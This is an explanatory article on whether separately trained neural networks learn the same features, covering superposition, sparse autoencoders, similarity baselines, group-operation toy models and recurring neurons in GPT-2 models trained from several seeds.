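# How universal learned features are across random seeds, model sizes and architectures

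## What it means for two networks to learn the same feature

Feature universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks learn to represent the same properties of their inputs. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a network does by working out what its internal parts compute. They mostly study one network at a time, so a researcher who finds a unit that responds to French text in one language model doesn't yet know whether other models have a similar unit.

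*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study a model instance, which is one architecture with one set of starting weights, trained on one dataset. But they want to draw conclusions about a population of models, which nobody has defined very well. If features recur across that population, a finding about one instance carries over to others. If they don't, researchers have to redo the work for every model, and perhaps again whenever a developer retrains it.

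Arguments about the goals of AI systems depend on the same premise, which is usually left unstated. A model can have a goal such as human approval only if it has an internal representation of human approval. If two separately trained models divide up the world differently, a conclusion about the goals of one gives little reason to expect the same of the other, because the second model may lack the concept that the goal is about.

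### The universality claim

The present debate goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on the inner workings of image classifiers. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks; weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that compute something recognisable; and "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third is the universality claim. It had precedents, including *Convergent Learning* (2015), which tried to align the units of networks from separate training runs.

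In 2020, the evidence that different networks learn the same features was thin, and Olah and colleagues described it as anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of low-level detector, for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also found a couple of low-level features in networks trained on a different set of photographs. They suspected that the claim was true in general, but left open whether these simple visual features were typical or exceptional.

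They also raised a problem that has never been fully resolved, which is that detectors for different features can have strongly correlated activity. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, will respond to many of the same photographs. Finding correlated units in two networks is therefore weaker evidence of universality than finding the same feature in both.

The answer matters a good deal for research strategy. If the claim held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up each new model's features in it. If it were mostly false, they would do better to study a few models that are particularly important to society. *Zoom In* also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers have to learn others afresh. Most later measurements are in effect attempts to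 place real networks on that range.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each coordinate of the layer's output a neuron, and its value on a given input the neuron's activation. A layer with 512 neurons turns each input into a list of 512 numbers, and the space of all such lists is the layer's activation space. For a language model, the input is a token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it.

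A "feature" usually means a property of the input that the network represents internally, normally as a direction in activation space. The direction may align with a single neuron or involve many. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They found "any function of the input" too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture. They found "a property humans can understand" too strict, because a network might rely on something that nobody understands yet. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

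The circularity is more than slight when the question is universality, because "reliably" already means "in one network after another". Features therefore recur by definition, at least in large enough networks. An experiment needs a definition that leaves open the possibility that features don't recur. In practice, researchers take whatever units their tool yields and count how many reappear in other networks.

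Single neurons are often poor units for comparing networks because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so individual neurons respond to more than one feature.

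Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with colour. They represent three features in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three arrows are evenly spaced around a circle. Each colour is a weighted sum of these arrows, but different colours can land on the same point. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue arrows together cancel two thirds of the red. If at most two of red, green and blue can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one colour, but salmon can no longer be represented. Superposition likewise works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

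Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. The survey by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the standard form. Write x for the layer's activation list. An encoder turns x into a much longer list f, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here E and D are weight matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises

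‖x − x̂‖² + α·(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum on the right penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input with few active units, and a larger α makes it use fewer. A common variant, TopK, drops the activity penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f. In the decoder equation, x̂ is c plus a weighted sum of the columns of D. Each column is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained such autoencoders on a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units, and examined one with 4,096 units most closely.

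Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reserve "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent, which is a useful distinction. An autoencoder is also a trained network, with its own random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). When latents from two models fail to match, the cause may therefore be the autoencoders rather than the models.

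### Four levels of sameness

Two networks can be the same in several senses, and people who disagree about universality are sometimes just using different ones. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Functional universality means only that networks behave the same way, as when two language models predict the same next token. Algorithmic universality means that they follow the same steps, as when every network that learns to sort strings uses the same sorting procedure. Representational universality means that they represent the same information, such as how far into the text a token is. Implementation universality is the most demanding, because it requires individual components to do the same specialised job in each model, such as a single neuron that responds to French text.

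All four are matters of degree, and two networks can match in one sense but not another. Two networks trained to sort can agree on every output but reach it by different steps, and two layers can carry the same information with no matching neurons. A low neuron-matching score therefore does not show whether the models share concepts.

Any measurement must also vary the model (seed, size or architecture), the data (amount, order or content) or the training procedure. Gurnee and colleagues assumed that changing only the seed is the smallest of these changes, and used it to get a rough bound on the similarity to expect from larger ones. Even so, only 1 to 5 percent of neurons passed their test. The reasoning is sensible, but because they compared neurons, their result doesn't bound how many features match.

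### Why position is no guide

Two networks can't be compared by matching neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and nothing in training favours one of them. Likewise, Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling the latents of a trained autoencoder makes its weights look quite different but leaves its function and features unchanged.

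Trott found something similar in attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. He looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open English language models, examining nine seeds at each of four sizes. These heads emerged at about the same point in training in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied considerably more.

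Reordering is the easy problem. The harder one is that two networks may use rotated axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, show how this happens in a network with two layers and no nonlinear function, which computes W₂W₁x. Choose any rotation O, apply it after the first layer, and undo it before the second:

W₂·O⁻¹·O·W₁·x = W₂·W₁·x

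The output is unchanged for every input, but each neuron in the middle layer now responds to a different mixture of things. Since O was arbitrary, a single neuron there could represent almost anything.

Real layers usually contain a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. They contrast such layers with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that successive layers of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) add to, where no axis is special. Brown and colleagues tested how much the nonlinearity matters. They took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy, rotated one layer at random, froze it, retrained the layers above, and repeated this up the network. Even after this retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

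The choice of axes therefore matters in such layers, yet separately trained networks don't settle on the same ones. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained from different starting weights. Even with the neurons reordered to match as well as possible, the correlation between them was well short of perfect and barely changed as the networks grew wider. It seems that many sets of axes work well, though a randomly chosen set does not.

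### Matching units, and what chance would give

With position ruled out, researchers pair units by similarity, in one of two basic ways. They can run both networks on the same inputs, record the activations u and v of two units, and compute the correlation

r = mean[(u − ū)(v − v̄)] / (σᵤ·σᵥ)

where ū and v̄ are the averages and σᵤ and σᵥ the standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the units rise and fall together perfectly. Or they can take the directions p and q that belong to two units and compute the cosine of the angle between them, p·q / (|p||q|), which needs no data at all.

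Cosine similarity makes sense only when both directions are in the same activation space, as with two autoencoders trained on one layer of one model. The axes of separately trained models have no common meaning, so correlation is the natural choice for comparing them, but it requires inputs that line up. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared only models that tokenize text the same way.

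Activation correlation measures whether two units are active at the same times, but not whether they have the same effects. Bricken and colleagues found an extreme example in two small language models trained from different seeds. Each had a latent that responded to "pone", an abbreviation for a scientific journal in citations, and the two latents' activations correlated at 0.98. But their effects on the scores of possible next tokens correlated negatively. Both latents predicted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects disagreed only on implausible tokens. When the researchers weighted effects by the tokens that actually came next, similarity of effect closely tracked similarity of activation. This is reassuring, but these models had only one layer, so a latent acted almost directly on the output. In a deep network, much more computation comes between a latent's activation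 and its effect on the output.

The rule for matching units also matters. If each unit is matched to its most similar counterpart, large networks look similar to everything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a toy example with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains a counterpart for every neuron in both. Each small network scores 1 against the large network and 0 against the other small one. Rules that allow each unit only one partner, such as the one-to-one matching that Paulo and Belrose apply to latents, at least prevent several units from sharing the same counterpart.

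Even a sound rule for comparing features produces scores that mean little by themselves. Picking the best of many comparisons inflates the score even when no real match exists. Suppose a researcher records responses to 100 independent inputs and compares one neuron with 10,000 unrelated ones. A typical correlation will be within 0.1 of zero, but the highest of the 10,000 will be a little under 0.4. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a similarity score is uninterpretable without a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gives when there is no real relation. They get this baseline by shuffling one network's inputs, so that its response to one sentence is paired with the other network's response to a different sentence, and recomputing the score many times. If the original procedure reported a maximum, each shuffled run must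 also report a maximum.

Other baselines control for different factors. Lan and colleagues pair latents at random. Gurnee and colleagues had activations on 100 million tokens, enough to make sampling noise negligible. They replaced the second network's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons, found the best match among the mixtures, and subtracted its correlation from that of the best match among the original neurons. The difference, which they call excess correlation, measures how much the match depends on the individual neurons and not just on what the layer as a whole contains. Brown and colleagues used untrained networks as their baseline and found that, at all but the narrowest width, two untrained networks matched each other better, neuron for neuron, than two trained ones did.

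### Two concepts, turned by 45 degrees

A small example shows how much can hang on these choices. Let s and t be the strengths of two concepts in an input, uncorrelated and each with variance 1. Network A has two neurons and gives one to each concept:

a₁ = s, a₂ = t

Network B represents the same concepts in the same plane, with its axes turned by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (s + t)/√2, b₂ = (t − s)/√2

The correlation between a₁ and b₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a₂ has the same correlation with either neuron of B. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ therefore gives 0.71 for both pairs. The shared fraction, meaning the proportion of neurons in A with a match in B, is 100 percent if the correlation threshold for a match is 0.5 and zero if it is 0.8.

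The networks are the same in both of those figures. B still encodes both concepts, since s = (b₁ − b₂)/√2 and t = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 recover them exactly. The two layers span the same subspace and differ only in the directions of their neurons. Khosla and Williams note that many different sets of single-neuron responses can produce the same overall geometry.

Counting matched neurons remains misleading even when the result is compared with a baseline of random rotations. Ignoring signs, axes turned by a random angle in the plane would match A's neurons at 0.90 on average, so B's excess correlation is about −0.19. This score correctly shows that B's neurons match A's worse than the baseline, but it wrongly suggests that the two networks learned different concepts. The gap between neuron similarity and concept similarity grows with more dimensions. With 512 uncorrelated concepts of equal variance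 and a random rotation, a neuron's best correlation would be only about 0.13, although a linear formula could still translate one layer into the other without error.

The distributions of s and t determine whether the original concepts can be found in B. If both follow a bell curve, the cloud of activations is round and no direction stands out. But if both are sparse, most inputs contain one concept or neither, and the points gather along two lines, 45 degrees away from B's neurons. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find such lines. If it did, its latents for B would correlate almost perfectly with A's neurons, and the shared fraction would be 100 percent at either threshold.

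Superposition makes this problem worse, because each network compresses its features into fewer dimensions in a different way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on common scores that compare whole layers. If two networks each encode the same n features in m neurons, through independent random mixtures, their expected similarity is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, it is about 0.09. In the paper's simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the latter were more heavily compressed.

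Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent random mixtures are a worst case, and real networks with similar architectures may well compress their features in related ways. But when they replaced the random encodings with ones trained from different seeds, the raw activations of the two systems again looked dissimilar, while the features recovered from them agreed almost perfectly as long as the compression was not too severe. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar increases in alignment in toy models and image networks when autoencoder latents are compared instead of neurons. The near-perfect agreement in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from autoencoders trained with the true features as their target. A language model's true features are unknown, so an autoencoder has to find the directions without that target.

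## Small networks trained on group operations

For a few mathematical tasks, researchers can list in advance every feature a network could use. They can then check which features each network learned, without relying on an autoencoder. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) did this for group composition. A group is a set of elements with an associative rule for combining any two into a third, plus an element that changes nothing and an inverse for every element. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their product, ab.

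Addition modulo 113 is the easiest example to follow. The elements are the numbers 0 to 112, and the "product" of two numbers is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The network receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to mark it as a number. It trains on some of the possible pairs (40 percent in the main experiment) and has to work out the results for the rest. It usually memorises the training pairs quickly and gets the others right only much later, a delay known as grokking.

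### Angles and matrices

Imagine a clock face with 113 hours. A whole number k, called the frequency, turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrapping at 113 happens by itself. The network stores the sine and cosine of each input's angle and combines them with the school identities, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

It then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct. Only frequencies 1 to 56 are distinct, since k and 113 − k describe the same circle traversed in opposite directions. One frequency is enough in principle, but the best wrong answer then scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. With several frequencies, different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so the right answer's total leads by a wider margin.

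Other groups need matrices in place of angles. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. Every finite group has a finite list of irreducible representations, the ones that don't split into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks carry out three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
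3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, the matrix in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113, ρ(a) is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 2πka/113, and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The features here are the irreducible representations, so each frequency counts as one feature, though it occupies a plane in activation space rather than a single direction.

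### One family, different members

Chughtai and colleagues used seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects (S5 and S6), and the even permutations of five objects. For each group, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a one-layer transformer, using four seeds for each. They also trained the MLP on S5 with 50 seeds.

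To test the proposed algorithm, the researchers analyzed one MLP trained on S5, which has 120 elements. The network used two of S5's six irreducible representations, not counting the trivial one, which sends everything to 1. The "sign" representation assigns each permutation +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation assigns each a 4 × 4 matrix. The traces for these two explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's output scores, and when the researchers discarded everything else, the loss (a measure of error) fell by 70 percent. When they removed the standard matrix for ab from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

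The other groups and architectures gave similar results. In every case, the representations that a network used accounted for at least 93 percent of its input and output weights, averaged over seeds. But which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order varied from seed to seed. For example, two of the S6 MLPs learned the standard representation and the same 5 × 5 representation in opposite orders. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, in which all networks draw on one family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which they all learn the same solutions from that family. In terms of the four levels of universality, the networks shared an algorithm but did not all use the same representations.

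Two networks can add using the same algorithm but share few frequencies. Suppose that each picks five of the 56 frequencies at random. On average they will have 5 × 5/56, or about 0.45, frequencies in common, which is 9 percent of the five each uses, and 61 percent of such pairs will have none in common.

The real networks shared about as many frequencies as random choice would give, so neither architecture shows any sign of preferring particular ones. The four transformers trained on addition modulo 113 used three or four frequencies each. One used 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. The six pairs of transformers had one shared frequency in total, against 1.3 expected from random choice. The four MLPs used 10 to 15 frequencies each, and their six pairs had 14 in common, against an expected 16. The MLP counts may overstate the number of independent choices, because a ReLU applied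 to a wave also produces a component at twice its frequency. In one MLP, five of the eleven frequencies were doubles of five others, modulo 113.

### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Researchers soon questioned the claim that all these networks share an algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues had found the product ρ(ab) in the hidden layer but hadn't fully explained how a layer of ReLUs multiplies two matrices. Later papers disagreed about whether it does.

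*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two different methods in transformers trained on modular addition. Both place a and b on a circle. In the "clock" method, the network multiplies sines and cosines, as above. In the "pizza" method, it averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. The midpoint lies at half the combined angle (or directly opposite), and the hidden layer then doubles the angle. With ω for 2πk/113, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza score for candidate c as

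|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The clock method has no left-hand factor. That factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, since their midpoint is then near the centre, so the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs. Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the experimenters changed the networks' width and attention strength. This looked like a counterexample even to weak universality.

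*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also disputed the account of permutation groups. It used the same architecture on S5 and S6 and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where it is just multiplication of +1s and −1s. The neurons sorted permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a subgroup divides the group into. For example, the two inputs to one such neuron cancel if and only if the combined permutation sends object 1 to position 5. There are 25 pairs of object and position, and together they identify any permutation of five objects. On this account, a neuron only has to distinguish zero from non-zero, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should not hurt performance. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the loss fell much further,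 which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both papers described the individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons combine. In the standard representation of S5, the 4 × 4 matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors. The neurons' weights correspond to the positions of these vectors along a line. The weights are therefore combinations of matrix entries, as the 2023 account required, and are also constant on cosets.

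Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that uses this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than testing every input. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. For roughly half it guaranteed nothing, and many of these depart from the explanation in identifiable ways. The coset account alone gave no useful guarantee for any network, though this may be partly because its proof was cruder. The best account of the shared algorithm is therefore verified for only about half of the networks, even on the most closely studied permutation group.

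The evidence for universality is stronger for modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that MLPs and transformers all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, the neurons of each frequency respond to a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. This description covers both the clock and pizza algorithms, but only by leaving out the details on which they differ.

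Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) replied more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59 and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. In the supposed clock networks, as in the pizza networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 percent of the variance. They found the same disc in a clock network that the original researchers had published. The pizza method predicts this disc, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Networks that receive a and b side by side, without adding them first, form a torus (the surface of a ring), but the disc is a linear projection of that torus.

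These results remove the main counterexample to a shared algorithm for modular addition, but they don't restore strong universality. Before comparing neurons, both papers relabel the inputs so that every neuron has frequency 1, which deliberately ignores the differences in frequency between the 2023 networks.

### What decides the choice

The overlap modulo 113 is at chance level because no frequency is easier to learn than any other. The inputs are arbitrary symbols, so relabelling them doesn't make the task easier or harder. Multiplying every number by 5, modulo 113, preserves sums, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b), but it turns frequency 1 into frequency 5. Since 113 is prime, some multiplier turns any frequency into any other. Concepts in natural data are unlikely to be interchangeable in this way (no relabelling of words turns French text into journal citations, for example), so modular addition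 probably underestimates how much larger models share.

The network also needs only a few frequencies, even when they are chosen at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, modulo 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90 percent chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score.

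A neuron's starting weights determine which frequency it learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show that each neuron initially contains a mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts out largest, and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights, grows fastest and crowds out the others. They call this a lottery ticket. Their network had 512 neurons for addition modulo 23, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Two such networks would therefore share every frequency, even though which neuron learned which was a matter of chance. McCracken and colleagues likewise found that one-layer MLPs learn every frequency when they receive the symbols directly, and far fewer when they have a trainable embedding or more layers. They don't know why. The shared fraction therefore depends on how many of the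 possible frequencies a network learns, as well as on how those frequencies are selected.

Networks learn the same representations much more consistently when the alternatives are few and unequal. In the main comparison by Chughtai and colleagues, all four S5 MLPs learned both the sign and the standard representations, and all four S6 transformers learned the same 5 × 5 representation. Simplicity is part of the reason. In the 50 extra S5 runs, the sign representation consistently came first, and the 6 × 6 representation never appeared. A similar order holds for the symmetries of a triangle, where *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reports that the delay between learning the one-dimensional and two-dimensional representations grows with the number of elements to be combined. But dimension is a poor measure of simplicity. The S5 networks often learned unnecessary 5 × 5 representations. They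 also learned the standard representation more often than "standard-sign", which has matrices of the same size and gives better performance for a given size of weights. Wu and colleagues explain this by the number of neurons required. A minimal complete circuit takes 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign.

In S5, which representation a network learns is partly predictable before training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the group's symmetry to compute which subspaces of the embedding could support a full solution. The two smallest, one for each 4 × 4 representation, each take up 16 of the 120 dimensions. All 20 seeds led to the same one, but a small change to the starting weights reversed the outcome. A random start puts about 13 percent of the embedding's squared size in each subspace, and when the researchers raised the unused one's share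 to 18 percent, all ten runs led to it instead. For addition modulo 113, the same criteria leave 56 subspaces tied, because any single frequency is enough to tell all the numbers apart. Jeong and colleagues note that the target subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

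## Individual neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds

Nobody can list in advance the features that an image classifier or a language model might use. The simplest way to compare such networks is neuron by neuron, because this needs no extra tool. *Convergent Learning* compared four image classifiers this way. They differed only in their starting weights and were almost equally accurate. For each neuron in one network, the researchers found the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17 percent of those in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This figure rose to 92 percent in the fourth layer and fell to 75 percent in the fifth.

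Some of the unmatched neurons were mixtures of neurons in the other network. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five neurons in one network predicted a neuron in the other fairly well. The researchers concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the axes within them. The evidence comes from the first two layers, because in the next three even a weighted sum of all the neurons predicted poorly.

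Some units recur even in vision models of different kinds. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (*Rosetta Neurons*, 2023) compared an image generator with other vision models on 1,600 generated images. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the five units most similar to the other.

### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues carried out the most detailed search of this kind in language models. They used a public replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family, trained from five seeds at each of two sizes. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072), and GPT-2 medium has 98,304 (24 layers of 4,096). They also ran the experiment on Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

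They took one run of each model as the reference and recorded activations on 100 million tokens of varied text. Then they correlated every neuron in the reference run with every neuron in each of the other runs, whatever its layer. For GPT-2 medium, this meant nearly 10 billion correlations for each pair of runs. The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱᵢ = mean over m of [ maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxₖ r(i, k) ]

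where m is one of the other four runs, j is any neuron in that run, and k is any of the random mixtures that serve as a baseline. To make the mixtures, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers, which approximately rotates the layer's axes.

Suppose a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 in every run. If the best mixture reaches only 0.2, the excess is 0.6. But if the neuron follows a signal that much of the layer carries, many mixtures will follow it too, and the best might reach 0.4, which reduces the excess to 0.4. A high excess therefore requires the other runs to represent the same signal and to have a separate neuron for it.

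In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed a threshold of 0.5, compared with 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that no threshold is principled. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on GPT-2 small with several thresholds. Late in training, 11.3 percent of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.7 percent at 0.5 and 2.4 percent at 0.6.

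A neuron with a close counterpart in one run usually has one in all of them, normally at a similar depth, so the low count isn't due to neurons that recur in only some runs. For each neuron in GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found its best correlation with a neuron in each of the other runs, then compared the highest of these values with the lowest. The average gap was only 0.05, and about 0.1 for the neurons that passed.

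The count overstates the number of distinct features, though, because several neurons in the reference run can share the same best match, and many of the recurring neurons had near duplicates in their own model. As many as 105 neurons responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they may all respond to one common feature while each also responds to different rare ones. Or each may compute a slightly different estimate of the same thing, and the model may benefit from averaging them.

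### What the recurring neurons respond to

The recurring neurons differ from the rest in ways that can be measured without matching neurons across models. They have larger weights than most neurons in their layer, even though training penalised large weights, which suggests that the model's performance depends on them. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one uncommon feature. The activity of the other neurons, measured before the nonlinear function, typically follows a bell curve. Superposition would produce this, because a sum of many unrelated signals tends towards a bell curve.

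To find out what the recurring neurons detect, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for instance for whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activity the label accounts for. The most common family is what they call unigram neurons. Each responds to one word or part of a word, and most are in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Of the 26 letters, 18 have such a recurring neuron.

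Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma. These are most common in the fifth to seventh layers. Position neurons, in the first three layers, respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. Syntax neurons, which respond to negation, plurals or verb forms, occur at all depths.

Neurons in the last family respond to topics, such as places in Canada, medical abstracts, or text in languages other than English. They are the hardest to count because no simple rule can label every token by topic. Gurnee and colleagues say their tests left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

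### What neurons do to the output

A neuron can also be described by its effects. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives each possible next token a score. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the same matrix gives its approximate direct effect on every token's score.

Almost all the recurring neurons in later layers affect token scores in a clear pattern. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the scores of those that don't.

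Suppression neurons are most active when the next token is in the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a token from the set, such as a year, is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many such neurons into one better-calibrated estimate.

The depths at which these neurons occur recur much more reliably than the individual neurons do. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. The researchers measured this pattern over all neurons, so it doesn't depend on a threshold for deciding whether neurons from different runs match.

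Neurons can also switch attention heads off. A head distributes a total attention of 1 over the current and earlier tokens and adds up information from them in those proportions. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the start-of-text marker contributes a vector 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to this marker adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that make heads attend more to the marker. When they removed one such neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

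### How an entropy neuron works

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. Because a last-layer neuron can affect only the final prediction, its large weights appeared to serve no purpose.

The explanation involves layer normalisation, a step that comes just before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the residual stream's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron works through this division:

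1. The neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. The addition increases the standard deviation of the stream.
3. Layer normalisation divides the whole stream by this larger number, so the part that the unembedding does use shrinks.
4. The scores of all tokens move closer together, but their order hardly changes.
5. The model's probabilities become more even. In other words, their entropy rises, and the model becomes less confident in the same prediction.

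For example, if two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88 percent, because the model makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 73 percent.

Gurnee and colleagues supported this by setting the neuron's activation to various values and measuring the entropy. They also found a neuron with nearly opposite output weights that lowers entropy. But the values they set might not occur naturally, and in some cases a higher activation reduced entropy, so they left open whether models use these neurons to express uncertainty.

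Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the test with the divisor in the final layer normalisation held fixed. Fixing the divisor made a large difference to the effect on loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained. It made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model.

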